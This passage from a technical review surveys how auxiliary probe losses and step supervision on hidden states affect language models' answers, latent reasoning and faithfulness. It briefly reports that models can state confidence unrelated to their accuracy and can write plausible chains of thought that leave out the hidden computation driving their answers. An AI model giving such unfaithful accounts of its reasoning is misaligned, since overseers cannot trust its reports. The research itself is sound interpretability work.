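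Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to disrupting what the model had already learned. A probe loss avoids that particular problem because it doesn't change the model's input or architecture, so their result isn't direct evidence against probe losses. But a technique that works well in models trained from scratch still needs to be tested in pretrained ones.

### Controls for each explanation

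Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results when part of the method changes.

| Possible reason for the gain | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| An unintended difference between the two training setups | Train the probe but block its gradient from entering the model | The gain remains |
| Regularisation or a change in effective learning rate | Flip the sign of the probe's gradient at random for each example | The gain remains |
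| Extra training on the answer, wherever it is applied | Put the one-bit loss at the output | The gain is about the same |
| Deep supervision that works only with the answer as its label | Train the probe on a related property that doesn't give away the answer | The gain disappears |
| A clearer comparison that later layers use | Fit fresh probes, then patch the hidden states | Probes improve, and patching changes the answers |

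The blocked-gradient run should match ordinary finetuning. If it doesn't, the cause must be a detail of the training code. For example, many training programs shrink all gradients together when their combined size exceeds a limit, so a probe's gradient can affect the model's updates even if it never reaches the hidden states.

A good choice for the related property is |log₂(a/b)|, which measures how far apart the two numbers are. It is the same for 570 and 580 in either order, so it doesn't reveal which is larger, but the model has to combine both magnitudes at the colon to compute it. An accuracy gain from this target would be much stronger evidence for better internal knowledge than a gain from a probe trained on the answer. If accuracy didn't rise, the researchers would still need to check with a fresh probe that the property had become easier to decode.

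Activation patching is the only one of these controls that directly tests whether the model uses the comparison. It replaces part of a hidden state during one run with the corresponding part from another. Suppose the model correctly answers "580" when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The researcher runs the same question with the numbers swapped, so that the first number is now the larger one, and records the colon's hidden state h_d. Back in the original question, the patch replaces the colon's state h with

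h′ = h + ((w·h_d − w·h)/‖w‖²)w

where w is the direction of a fresh probe. This gives the probe the same output as in the swapped question and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. If later layers use that direction to choose between the first and second number, the model should now wrongly answer "5.7 × 10²".

The correct text is "580" in both questions, so patching a direction that only encodes the next token would change little. This helps distinguish a direction that encodes the comparison from one that encodes the finished answer. The researcher should patch several layers, because a model may have selected its answer well before the layer at 90 percent depth.

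The patch also needs a baseline, since any large change to a hidden state can disturb the answer. Xun compared pushes along the probe's direction with equally large pushes in random directions at the same place. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the probe's direction had no more effect than random ones. It made the answers worse in four early stages and helped in only one combination. With Xun's threshold, about two of the 48 would stand out by chance, so the single improvement may be due to chance. Xun tested only one simple kind of push and doesn't claim that other interventions would fail. But the result shows that an almost perfect probe can often point in a direction that has little influence on the output.

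For the number task, the most informative questions are those that only the probe-loss version of a model gets right. If a clearer comparison corrected the errors on these questions, erasing the comparison direction should bring many of the errors back, and erasing a random direction should not.

The four training controls would take about 140 GPU-hours for all seven models with five seeds each, plus tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B alone would take about 20 GPU-hours, and it is the best model to start with because its accuracy gain is large enough that losing part of it would be noticeable.

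## When information a probe can read reaches the text

Yuchi and colleagues attribute their average gain of 3.22 points to clearer hidden states, but they report no probe results for the finetuned models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured both hidden states and text. Dingeto's method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains linear heads together with a language model so that chosen facts can be decoded from the hidden states. Dingeto then tested how often a text about the hidden states got those facts right.

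A separate model wrote that text to describe the hidden states of the model trained with the heads, so RECAP is only indirect evidence about whether a probe loss improves a model's own answers.

### A model that describes hidden states

The descriptions came from a natural-language autoencoder, a technique that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of a hidden state, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered state is close to the original.

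A close reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Dingeto took a released pair for Qwen-2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The original descriptions scored 0.84 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but most of that score came from the general topic, and only about 2 percent of the specific claims made a noticeable difference when changed. The test can miss some claims that matter, so the true share may be higher.

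Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that mattered to the reconstruction didn't help, so Dingeto changed the model whose hidden states the verbalizer describes. RECAP trains that model with the probe-loss objective. The heads predict facts about the preceding text, and their loss is weighted by w instead of β. After training, Dingeto fitted new probes to measure what was decodable and trained a new verbalizer on the changed hidden states.

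### Stories with known facts

The first test used small transformers that Dingeto trained from scratch on 120,000 template stories. Each story had a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The heads read a position between these two groups, so the hidden state there could contain the first three facts but not the last two.

With the heads, fresh probes decoded the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs, two of which used a different template about a marketplace. The verbalizer stated them correctly almost every time. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, it put Mia at a market with a mirror when describing the standard model's hidden state, but included the forest and the compass when describing the RECAP model's. In one pair of runs, 733 of 1,200 claims about the first three facts were false for the standard model and none were for the RECAP model. The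 verbalizer still invented the activity and the ending, and 706 of its 800 claims about them were false.

In the standard models, information that a probe could read did not always reach the text. Fresh probes read the name perfectly, but the verbalizer got it right only 44 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the run. In the marketplace stories, probes read 55 to 72 percent of the facts correctly, while the verbalizer stated only 15 to 26 percent correctly.

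The heads may have helped by making each fact a larger part of the hidden state. In the Mia example, changing the name in the description lowered the reconstruction score by 0.01 for the standard model and by 0.33 for the RECAP model. Training therefore gave the verbalizer a much stronger incentive to get the name right. This is only one example, but it suggests that the strength of a fact's representation in the hidden state can matter even when a probe's accuracy is already perfect.

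### Pythia-160M

Dingeto then continued pretraining Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens, with heads at layer 6 that predicted which of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. New probes for these words reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a control model trained the same way without the heads.

The descriptions improved too, but remained unreliable. Between 44 and 46 percent of the words the verbalizer named had occurred, depending on the run, compared with at most 6 percent for the control. In the main run, it named 29 percent of the words that were present, compared with 7 percent for the control.

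A fresh probe did considerably better than the verbalizer with the same hidden states. When Dingeto set the probe to find the same share of the words that were present as the verbalizer did, its precision (the share of the words it picked that were correct) was about 80 percent, compared with 44 to 63 percent for the verbalizer across all the versions Dingeto tried.

One of those versions had a redesigned reader, which received the hidden state as six input tokens instead of one. The reader also had its own head, which predicted the words from the reader's last hidden state before it began to write. The words became decodable from that state, at 0.79 to 0.81, but the precision of the generated text stayed between 0.56 and 0.63. Neither a model six times larger nor a direct reward for true statements closed the gap.

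This redesign is the part of the study closest to probe-loss finetuning. The extra loss acted on the model that writes the text, at the token from which it starts writing, as the comparison probe does in the number task. The loss made the information decodable, but the text still fell well short of what the probe could read. Dingeto suggests that the difficulty is turning many overlapping signals into a sequence of words. A number comparison needs only one yes-or-no fact, so it may not face this difficulty.

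### The cost to the language model

Dingeto measured the heads' effect on language modelling as the increase in loss on new text. The loss is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. An increase of 0.010 nats per token lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 1 percent on (geometric) average, a factor of e⁻⁰·⁰¹⁰.

The language modeling loss rose by 0.001 nats for the story models and 0.010 for Pythia with 64 words. The 95 percent confidence interval for Pythia is −0.015 to 0.034, so its loss may not have risen at all. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by 13 to 18 percent. Part of this increase may come from the weight w, which was 1.0 with 512 words and only 0.1 with 64.

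### Losses that a head can minimise without decoding anything

The first attempt with 512 words failed. The head loss fell during training, but fresh probes couldn't decode the words any better. Most of the words were rare, and the heads had learned to predict "absent" every time.

The arithmetic shows why this worked. Suppose a word occurs in 1.5 percent of passages. A head that gives "present" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If it always gives a probability of 0.015, its average loss is

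−0.015 log 0.015 − 0.985 log 0.985 ≈ 0.078

The head has removed 89 percent of the loss without using any information from the hidden state. Dingeto fixed this by weighting the rare "present" cases in inverse proportion to their frequency, up to a factor of 100. In the example, each "present" case would have a weight of about 67. Both outcomes then contribute about equally to the loss, and the best constant prediction is close to 0.5, so the head can lower its loss substantially only by distinguishing between passages. With this change, fresh probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for all 512 words.

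The target also determined how small w could be. With 64 words and no balancing, the heads made the words more decodable at w = 1.0 but had almost no effect at 0.3 or below. A head that predicted which of the 64 words appeared eight tokens earlier still worked at w = 0.03, where a fresh probe was right 95 percent of the time and there was no detectable harm. These are single runs, but they show that a probe weight about as low as the number study's 0.02 can be enough for one target and far too low for another.

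### Drift, fading and use

A probe can stop working even though the hidden states still contain the information. Dingeto fitted probes to a model, trained the model further and found that the old probes' accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map from the new hidden states to the old ones, with an added offset, restored their accuracy. This drift affects probes that take no part in training. Keeping a frozen probe in the loss would push the hidden states to stay readable by that probe, so the result is not evidence against doing so.

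Fading makes the information harder to decode, even for newly trained probes. When Dingeto kept training the Pythia model on text alone, the average AUROC for the 64 words fell from 0.99 to 0.84 in 250 steps and to 0.80 in 2,000, close to the control's 0.78. Applying the head loss every tenth step kept it at about 0.87.

The fading suggests that the language model made little use of the words in this form, since training on text didn't preserve them. A patching test supports this, because replacing the supervised hidden state barely changed the model's behaviour (by a reported 0.003). Dingeto concludes that RECAP certifies what a hidden state stores but not what the model uses.

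The number task is more favourable in this respect because its text loss also rewards the comparison. Later finetuning on something else could still undo the gain, and Yuchi and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Separate directions for knowing and saying

Information that a probe decodes easily can still have little effect on the model's answer if the probe and the rest of the model read different directions in the hidden state. Let k be the direction from which a probe reads the correct answer, and s the direction from which another probe reads the answer the model will write. Researchers often describe these as knowing and saying, although "knowing" here means only that a probe can read the correct answer.

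If both vectors have length 1 and training moves the hidden state a distance d along k, the saying score s·h changes by

d(s·k) = d cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Suppose the saying score has to rise by 0.9 to correct an answer. With a cosine of 0.3, the hidden state must move a distance of 3 along k. With a cosine of 0.03 it must move 30, and at a right angle no distance is enough. The probe loss is unlikely to push that far, because its gradient shrinks once the probe is confidently right.

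Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured such angles. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model chose. Each probe has one direction per option, so they compared the spaces that the two sets of directions span. The average angle between the spaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and close to 90 in later ones, compared with about 89 for random spaces. Across eight benchmarks, the first probe and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed more often where the angle was larger (a rank correlation of 0.98). For Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.62, which is not statistically significant with so few benchmarks.

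*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied mathematics problems that have no solution because information is missing or contradictory. A "knowing" probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, and a "saying" probe predicted whether the model's response treated it as solvable. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65 across seven models. Adding a hint that the problem might be unsolvable to the prompt changed only the saying probe's prediction in 19 to 55 percent of cases, and only the knowing probe's in 7 to 18 percent. However, both probes read tokens from the response, so the saying probe could partly rely on what the model had already written.

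*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports an even wider separation. One probe predicted how often Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer, compared with a typical value of about 0.02 for two random directions in a space of that size.

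These angles can mislead, because two probes with perpendicular directions can still agree on every question. Suppose a hidden state has two entries that both always equal the correct answer. If one probe reads the first entry and the other reads the second, their directions are perpendicular but their predictions are identical. The example also shows how a probe loss can fail, since it could strengthen only the first entry.

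The angle also depends on how researchers estimate the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average hidden states instead of regression probes, the cosine rose as high as 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 if it also solved the problem in the same response.

### Changing what the model says

Interventions on hidden states test whether these directions matter. Park and colleagues moved the hidden state along the saying directions until the saying scores matched the knowing scores. With one direction of each kind and no offsets, the change is

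h′ = h + (k·h − s·h)s

This leaves everything at right angles to s unchanged. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3. Qwen2.5 7B improved only from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, although its probe reached 80.1.

The benefit was smaller when Qwen wrote its own answers without seeing any options. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 44.2 percent on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6 to 90.7 percent on GSM8K. Directions from multiple-choice questions therefore transferred only weakly to ordinary text.

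Miao and Ungar also acted on the saying direction. They used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question, then pushed the hidden states along the stated-confidence direction by the amount needed to reach it. For Mistral-7B, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points. (A researcher could also finetune a model on the probe's confidence estimates, but this method leaves the weights unchanged.)

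Both methods work by copying the probe's reading into the direction that controls the output. A probe loss only strengthens the direction that the probe reads, which can affect the output much less. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), models answered questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, probes recovered the correct answer at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 53 percent of the time.

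Ding and Zhang erased a direction that encoded the answer in Qwen2.5-7B. This removed 96 percent of the difference in output probabilities between a question and the same question with cause and effect swapped, so the model was using that direction. But pushing the hidden state along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying in the entire hidden state from a similar question that agreed with common sense corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers. This result is less informative than it looks, because they copied the state at the very top of the model's 28 layers, where it may already contain a "yes" or "no".

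Xiros and colleagues found that the same intervention can work in one model and fail in another. In two Qwen3 models, pushing along the knowing and saying directions made the models more likely to recognise unsolvable problems. The researchers had to restrict the pushes to tokens where the knowing probe indicated an unsolvable problem, because otherwise the smaller model also rejected many solvable ones. In the larger model, the knowing direction alone worked best. In Gemma and Llama, the pushes changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on the answers at any strength.

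Gemma and Llama also had the lowest cosines of these four models, as expected from the geometry. But pushing directly along the saying direction also failed in both, so the angle can't be the whole explanation. The direction a probe uses to predict what a model will write may not control what it writes.

Changing a direction that influences answers doesn't always improve them either. In the deception experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high both for the truth probe and for influence on the answer. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and four changed the other way, but the model became no more accurate.

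### Conditions for a better written answer

These interventions leave the model's weights fixed, whereas finetuning can also change how later layers use the hidden state. Finetuning may therefore help even where an intervention fails, but the experiments suggest when to expect a gain.

The written answer has to depend on the property, as it does in the number task. RECAP's Pythia model apparently made little use of the supervised words, and its behaviour barely responded to them. Supervising one property also shouldn't be expected to help with others. For words outside the supervised 64, the RECAP model's probes were no better than the control's at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

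Later layers must also be able to use the information at the token and layer where the probe loss puts it. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this in Pythia-1.4B by pushing hidden states towards the answer that a probe had decoded. After only 1,000 steps of pretraining, this corrected 3 of 324 errors, and even pushing towards the known correct answer corrected only 9. In the fully trained model, pushing towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while pushing in a random direction corrected 21. Pushing towards the probe's answer also raised overall accuracy from 32 to 75 percent, counting any right answers that it made wrong. The probed layer differed between the two stages, so the comparison isn't exact, but the trained model could clearly use information that it had failed to use on its own.

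Where a hidden state is changed can matter as much as the direction in which it is changed. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B gathers information about its confidence at the line break right after its answer, then passes it to the colon after which it states its confidence. Pushing the hidden state at the line break changed the stated confidence most at layers 21 to 25, and pushing it at the colon had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. Pushing it one token after the line break had no effect. Intervening can also fail at the place where a probe works best. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes could read the count from the objects' last-layer hidden states, but those states no longer influenced the prediction. The objects' middle-layer states did influence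 it, although probes recovered little from them.

Other weaknesses in the model can hide the benefit of an extra loss. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained small transformers on paper-folding puzzles with one to four folds, using heads that predicted the state of the paper after each fold. On puzzles with five to eight folds, accuracy was 2.1 percent without the heads and 2.6 percent with them. Rotary encoding, a different way of encoding token positions, raised accuracy to 65.1 percent without the heads and 66.7 percent with them.

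The text loss should train the model to express the property while the probe loss makes it clearer, because only the text loss reaches the layers above the probe. RECAP's story experiment is consistent with this, because the verbalizer stated the facts correctly after training on the changed states. But training on text does not guarantee that the text will be as accurate as a probe. The redesigned reader learned to write descriptions while its head made the words decodable, and its text remained less accurate. To test how much the timing matters in the number task, one could train with the probe loss first and the text loss second, and compare the result with training on both at once.

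Finally, the probe must not be able to reach a low loss through a shortcut. Always predicting "absent" gave a low loss for 512 rare words, but a constant prediction can't do that for number pairs if the larger number comes first half the time. A probe could still compare only the first digits, so researchers should also test the fresh probe on close pairs.

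## Supervising the intermediate steps of reasoning

Comparing two numbers takes one step, and the probe's label determines the answer. Many problems take several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Extra losses on hidden states can help with these problems too, sometimes by more than the average gain of 3.22 points in number comparison. But most of these experiments train models to write fewer steps, or none, so the gains don't show that a model writes better reasoning.

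### Why the final answer gives little guidance

*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle whose number of steps is easy to control. Several chains of nodes start from one source. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the last node of one chain. The model has to name the first node after the source in that chain. This means following k links backwards, and the model needs the result of each step to take the next.

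Suppose there are five chains and the model writes no steps. If it follows no links, it can only give each of the five candidates a probability of 0.2, and the loss on the answer is −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. If it follows every link except the last, it still can't tell which candidate is right, so the loss is the same. Because the answer loss doesn't reward this partial progress, it does little to help the model learn the procedure one step at a time.

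Ashuach and colleagues gave the model a target for each step. They ended the prompt with k dots and trained a linear head to read the last-layer hidden state hᵢ at dot i and predict vᵢ, the node that the model should have reached after i steps. The objective was

answer loss + λ × (1/k) Σ −log P(vᵢ | hᵢ)

with λ = 1. This is the probe-loss objective with one target per step. After 20,000 training updates on the answer alone, Qwen3-1.7B could follow 2 links and Qwen3-4B could follow 3. With the extra loss, they could follow 18 and 15. Both versions had the dots, so the loss made the difference, and the researchers removed the head before testing.

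In other tasks, where each target belongs is less obvious. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) puts it at the earliest point in the question where the text so far is enough to work out the step. For example, if a question says that a coin shows heads, Alice flips it, and then Bob flips it, the intermediate result "tails" belongs right after Alice's flip. A simple rule can find these points in some tasks, and for others the method uses a stronger language model to mark them.

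### How SIM-CoT works

Worked solutions to mathematics problems already contain a target for each step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, trained models on about 385,000 school problems with solutions written as equations. One solution reads 12 × 3 = 36, 9 × 2 = 18, 17 × 2 = 34, 36 + 18 + 34 = 88. The finished model doesn't write these equations. It replaces them with latent steps, which are hidden states that it feeds back to itself as input:

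1. The model reads the question. Its last-layer hidden state at the final position is the first latent step, z₁.
2. Normally the model would pick a token at this point and read that token next. Instead it reads z₁ itself, which produces z₂, and repeats this until it has K latent steps.
3. The model returns to ordinary text and writes the answer.
4. During training, a second language model, called the decoder, receives zₖ and learns to write equation k.
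5. After training, the researchers remove the decoder.

The objective is a weighted sum of the loss on the answer and the decoder's loss:

λ_lm × answer loss + λ_step × Σ −log P(equation k | zₖ)

The gradient of the second term passes through the decoder into zₖ and on into the model's weights, as it does with a probe loss. It also reaches the earlier latent steps, because zₖ depends on them.

The first three stages come from Coconut, an earlier method by Hao and colleagues that has no decoder. Wei and colleagues found that Coconut's accuracy generally rose from one latent step to four, but that training with five sometimes collapsed, with accuracy as low as 12.5 percent. In a collapsed model, the latent steps had become almost identical, with an average distance between them of 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run. They also mostly encoded numbers without the operators. With the decoder,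 training stayed stable with up to eight latent steps.

They also added the decoder to CODI, which trains a model's hidden states to resemble those it has when it writes out its steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the decoder. GSM8K resembles the training data, GSM-Hard has larger numbers, and MultiArith and SVAMP are other collections of word problems. The last column gives the percentage for the same model finetuned to write out its steps.

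| Model and method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP | GSM8K, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 → 44.8 | 8.1 → 9.3 | 83.5 → 90.8 | 36.2 → 40.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 → 42.6 | 9.4 → 9.4 | 93.0 → 92.8 | 41.7 → 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2 → 42.2 | 7.0 → 9.3 | 63.3 → 87.7 | 43.7 → 43.9 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 → 56.1 | 11.9 → 12.7 | 95.0 → 96.2 | 60.6 → 61.5 | 58.4 |
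| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8 → 62.3 | 14.3 → 14.6 | 98.7 → 98.8 | 73.3 → 74.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 → 64.1 | 15.5 → 16.3 | 99.5 → 100.0 | 78.1 → 79.4 | 71.7 |

The decoder helps Coconut much more than CODI, perhaps because CODI already gets some indirect guidance from the written steps. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a difference must exceed about 2.7 points to be significant. The gains of 0.6 and 1.5 points over CODI are below that threshold, and the gains of 3.0 and 3.4 are only just above it.

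On GSM8K, only GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, did better with latent steps than with written ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 7.6 points lower with latent steps, but it generated about 7 tokens per problem instead of 27.

### How much the decoder does itself

A decoder is far more powerful than a linear probe, so a low decoder loss is weaker evidence about the latent step. During training, the decoder receives the correct beginning of each equation. Given "12 × 3 =", it may be able to compute 36 itself, in which case z₁ needs to encode only the two factors and the operator.

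*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) measured how much a similar decoder relied on seeing the correct preceding tokens. The decoder ranked the correct next token first 84.3 percent of the time when it saw them, but only 64.5 percent of the time when it had to continue from its own tokens.

A larger decoder can reduce accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B improved from 52.7 to 56.1 percent on GSM8K with a decoder of its own size, but fell to 50.4 percent with a 3-billion-parameter decoder and 50.0 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders' representations don't match those of the small model. A stronger decoder may also rely less on the latent step, which then has less to encode.

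Fan and colleagues also showed that step targets can work without a decoder. Their method, LOTUS, adds 150 positions after the question, 25 for each of six steps, and runs the model over all of them in six rounds. The step loss trains each position to predict one token of the written solution, using the output matrix the model uses to write text. Llama 3.2 3B scored 70.0 percent on GSM8K with these targets and 63.3 percent without them. It scored 69.9 percent when the targets went through a decoder and 71.5 percent when it wrote out the steps. But on GPT-2, the decoder version scored 35.5 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for the version without a decoder.

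The gain of 6.7 points is good evidence that step targets help, because the rest of the method stayed the same. Extra training on the answer is also a less plausible explanation for this gain than for the gain in the number task, since most of the targets are intermediate results. The exception is the last equation, which in the example above ends in the answer, 88, so a run without that target would be a useful control.

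### Outcome and process supervision

The decoder is only one part of the training that makes latent steps work. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these parts by training GPT-2 on the same mathematics problems in several ways (*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*).

| Training | Best accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Answer only, without latent steps | 18.7 |
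| Latent steps, loss on the answer only | 18.3 |
| Latent steps, losses on the answer and the decoder | 18.2 |
| Gradual replacement of written steps | 31.2 |
| Gradual replacement, with latent steps pulled towards average token vectors | 23.2 |
| Gradual replacement with a decoder, one latent vector per step | 34.9 |
| Gradual replacement with a decoder, two latent vectors per step | 39.1 |
| Written steps | 43.1 |

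Training on the outcome alone made the latent steps useless. Most of the gradient from the answer reached the first latent step, and little reached the other five. The hidden states also drifted away from the vectors for written steps. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, scoring 33.8 percent with latent steps, 33.0 with answers alone and 60.2 with written steps, so model size was not the main problem.

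Chen and colleagues divide the remedies, which they call process supervision, into two kinds. Trajectory supervision trains the latent steps to support the steps that follow. It replaces the first written equation with a latent step while the model still has to write the others, then replaces another every three epochs. At stage k the loss is

−Σ log P(equation j | first k latent steps, equations k + 1 to j − 1)

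summed over the equations j that remain. In the example, the model must still write 36 + 18 + 34 = 88 after latent steps have replaced the first three equations, so those steps have to supply the three numbers. This raised accuracy to 31.2 percent, provided the researchers reset the optimiser at each stage. Without the reset it reached 24.7 percent. The same schedule without any written equations to predict gave only 18.7.

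Space supervision makes each latent step encode its own equation. Doing this with the decoder added 3.7 points with one latent vector per step. Using two vectors per step brought the total gain to 7.9 points, but this also doubles the space available to each step, so the gain can't all be attributed to the decoder. Pulling each latent step towards the average of its equation's token vectors lowered accuracy by 8 points. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so 12 − 3 and 3 − 12 have the same average.

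The analysis uses information theory to explain the benefit of the decoder. The mutual information between a latent step L and its equation S is

I(L; S) = H(S) − H(S | L)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the equation S before seeing the latent step L, and H(S | L) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(S) depends only on the data, and a decoder's average loss can't fall below H(S | L). A low loss therefore guarantees that the latent step contains a lot of information about the equation.

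Chen and colleagues trained new decoders on the frozen latent steps to test what information the steps held. Their figures support a looser link between this information and accuracy than the strict dependence they report. When the new decoder was a small transformer, its loss was 0.824 for latent steps trained on the answer alone, 0.722 for gradual replacement and 0.375 for gradual replacement with a decoder. The loss was highest, at 1.097, for the method that pulled latent steps towards averages, yet this method answered more questions correctly than training on the answer alone.

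Chen and colleagues suggest that the decoder failed without gradual replacement because the latent steps stored the equations for the decoder, but the model did not use them when it answered. This matters for probe losses because the information would be decodable but unused. However, the loss of their fresh decoders fell only from 0.824 to 0.775, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the equations had barely become easier to decode. On either explanation, the decoder helped only when the text loss also required the intermediate results.

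### More accurate answers with fewer written steps

All these methods use written steps as training targets, but the finished models write only an answer. Their gains come from better hidden computation, and there is almost no written reasoning to assess. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer method that also adds a loss used only during training, and evaluates it on final-answer accuracy and the number of tokens generated. Wei and colleagues can use their decoder to turn each latent step into an equation, which helps diagnose errors. But the decoder writes that text, just as a separate verbalizer wrote the descriptions in Dingeto's experiments.

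Higher accuracy doesn't establish that the model follows the intended hidden steps. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, trained GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, where the model must work out which of two concepts a chain of links leads to. They changed a link so that the other concept became correct. Over ten epochs, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent, but among the questions the model got right, the share on which it switched to the new correct answer fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent.

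Step targets partly corrected this. In further runs, Jin and colleagues trained each latent step to predict the first token of the concept reached in the step it replaced. At the end of training, the model followed the change in 30 percent of cases instead of 10 percent, and its accuracy was also higher. A model that wrote its steps followed the change in about 72 percent of cases, although it answered only 76 percent of the original questions correctly. The step targets therefore improved more than accuracy, but these results come from one small model on one task.

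Ashuach and colleagues also found that a model can write a plausible chain of thought while its answer is determined by a hidden computation that the chain of thought leaves out. Improving the hidden steps therefore may not necessarily make the written ones more informative.

### The missing test on written chains

Written reasoning can improve by containing more true steps or by becoming more faithful, meaning that the steps better reflect how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a chain of reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the written steps. Even a chain with only true steps is unfaithful in this sense if the model would have given the same answer whatever the chain contained.

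As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether a probe loss improves the accuracy or faithfulness of written chains of thought. The closest work is *Drop the Act* (2026), which uses a probe to filter chains for reinforcement learning rather than as a loss.

The test is worth running because written chains of reasoning have the same kind of gap as short answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cites a finding by Mehrafarin and colleagues that a chain's hidden states can yield the right answer even when the chain ends in a wrong one.

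A simple experiment would finetune a model on written solutions with and without a probe loss. It would be better to train the probe to predict 36 at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, than at the "=" in "12 × 3 =", where the text loss already trains the model to write 36. The researchers would score each written equation as well as the answer. To test faithfulness, they could change 36 to 46 in a finished chain and have the model continue from there. If the model uses what it has written, its final sum should change from 88 to 98.

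### Chess commentary and auxiliary tasks in text

The best evidence about the accuracy of written claims comes from a study without probes. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B to comment on chess moves. Before this, they trained some versions to choose the best move, predict the board after a move and name a legal move. The model answered all of these tasks in text, so every loss applied to its output.

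The researchers described the board either in FEN, which packs the whole position into one line of letters and digits, or as a diagram with eight rows of characters. Before any finetuning, Qwen3-8B predicted the position after a move much more accurately with diagrams, getting an average of 47.4 percent of the board's eight rows right, compared with 3.9 percent with FEN.

Another language model judged the commentary with the help of 18 chess tools, which could, for example, list the squares a piece attacks or ask a chess engine to rate a move. It split each commentary into claims and each claim into facts it could check, and counted a claim as correct only if every fact was true. The table gives the percentage of correct claims, with the error rate in brackets. (The two don't add up to 100, so one isn't simply the reverse of the other.)

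| Warm-up | Commentary with FEN | Commentary with diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 (39.0) | 44.0 (32.2) |
| In FEN | 50.7 (23.2) | 41.7 (35.7) |
| In diagrams | 44.0 (36.3) | 51.0 (27.9) |

When the warm-up and the commentary used the same notation, the warm-up raised claim accuracy by 17.0 points for FEN and 7.0 for diagrams. A warm-up in diagrams also helped with FEN commentary, though it hardly lowered the error rate. A warm-up in FEN didn't help with diagram commentary.

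The test had only 50 positions. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 points across commentaries, the difference in mean accuracy between two separate sets of 50 has to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant. Using the same positions for every version may lower this threshold, but only the 17-point gain looks reliable.

It is also unclear how much the auxiliary tasks contributed, because the commentary test did not include a warm-up on best moves alone. Kim and colleagues ran a similar control for choosing moves. With diagrams, Qwen3-14B found the best move 20.6 percent of the time after training on 100,000 best-move examples. Adding 200,000 auxiliary examples raised this to 22.6 percent, and adding 200,000 more best-move examples instead raised it to 22.2 percent. The auxiliary tasks therefore helped about as much as more examples of the main task.

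Commentary can become more accurate without the model reasoning any better, since the model comments on a move it has been given and doesn't use the text to reach a decision. The warm-up in diagrams also led the model to write more illegal sequences of moves than the original model did. The finetuned model described longer continuations, which gave it more chances to lose track of the board.

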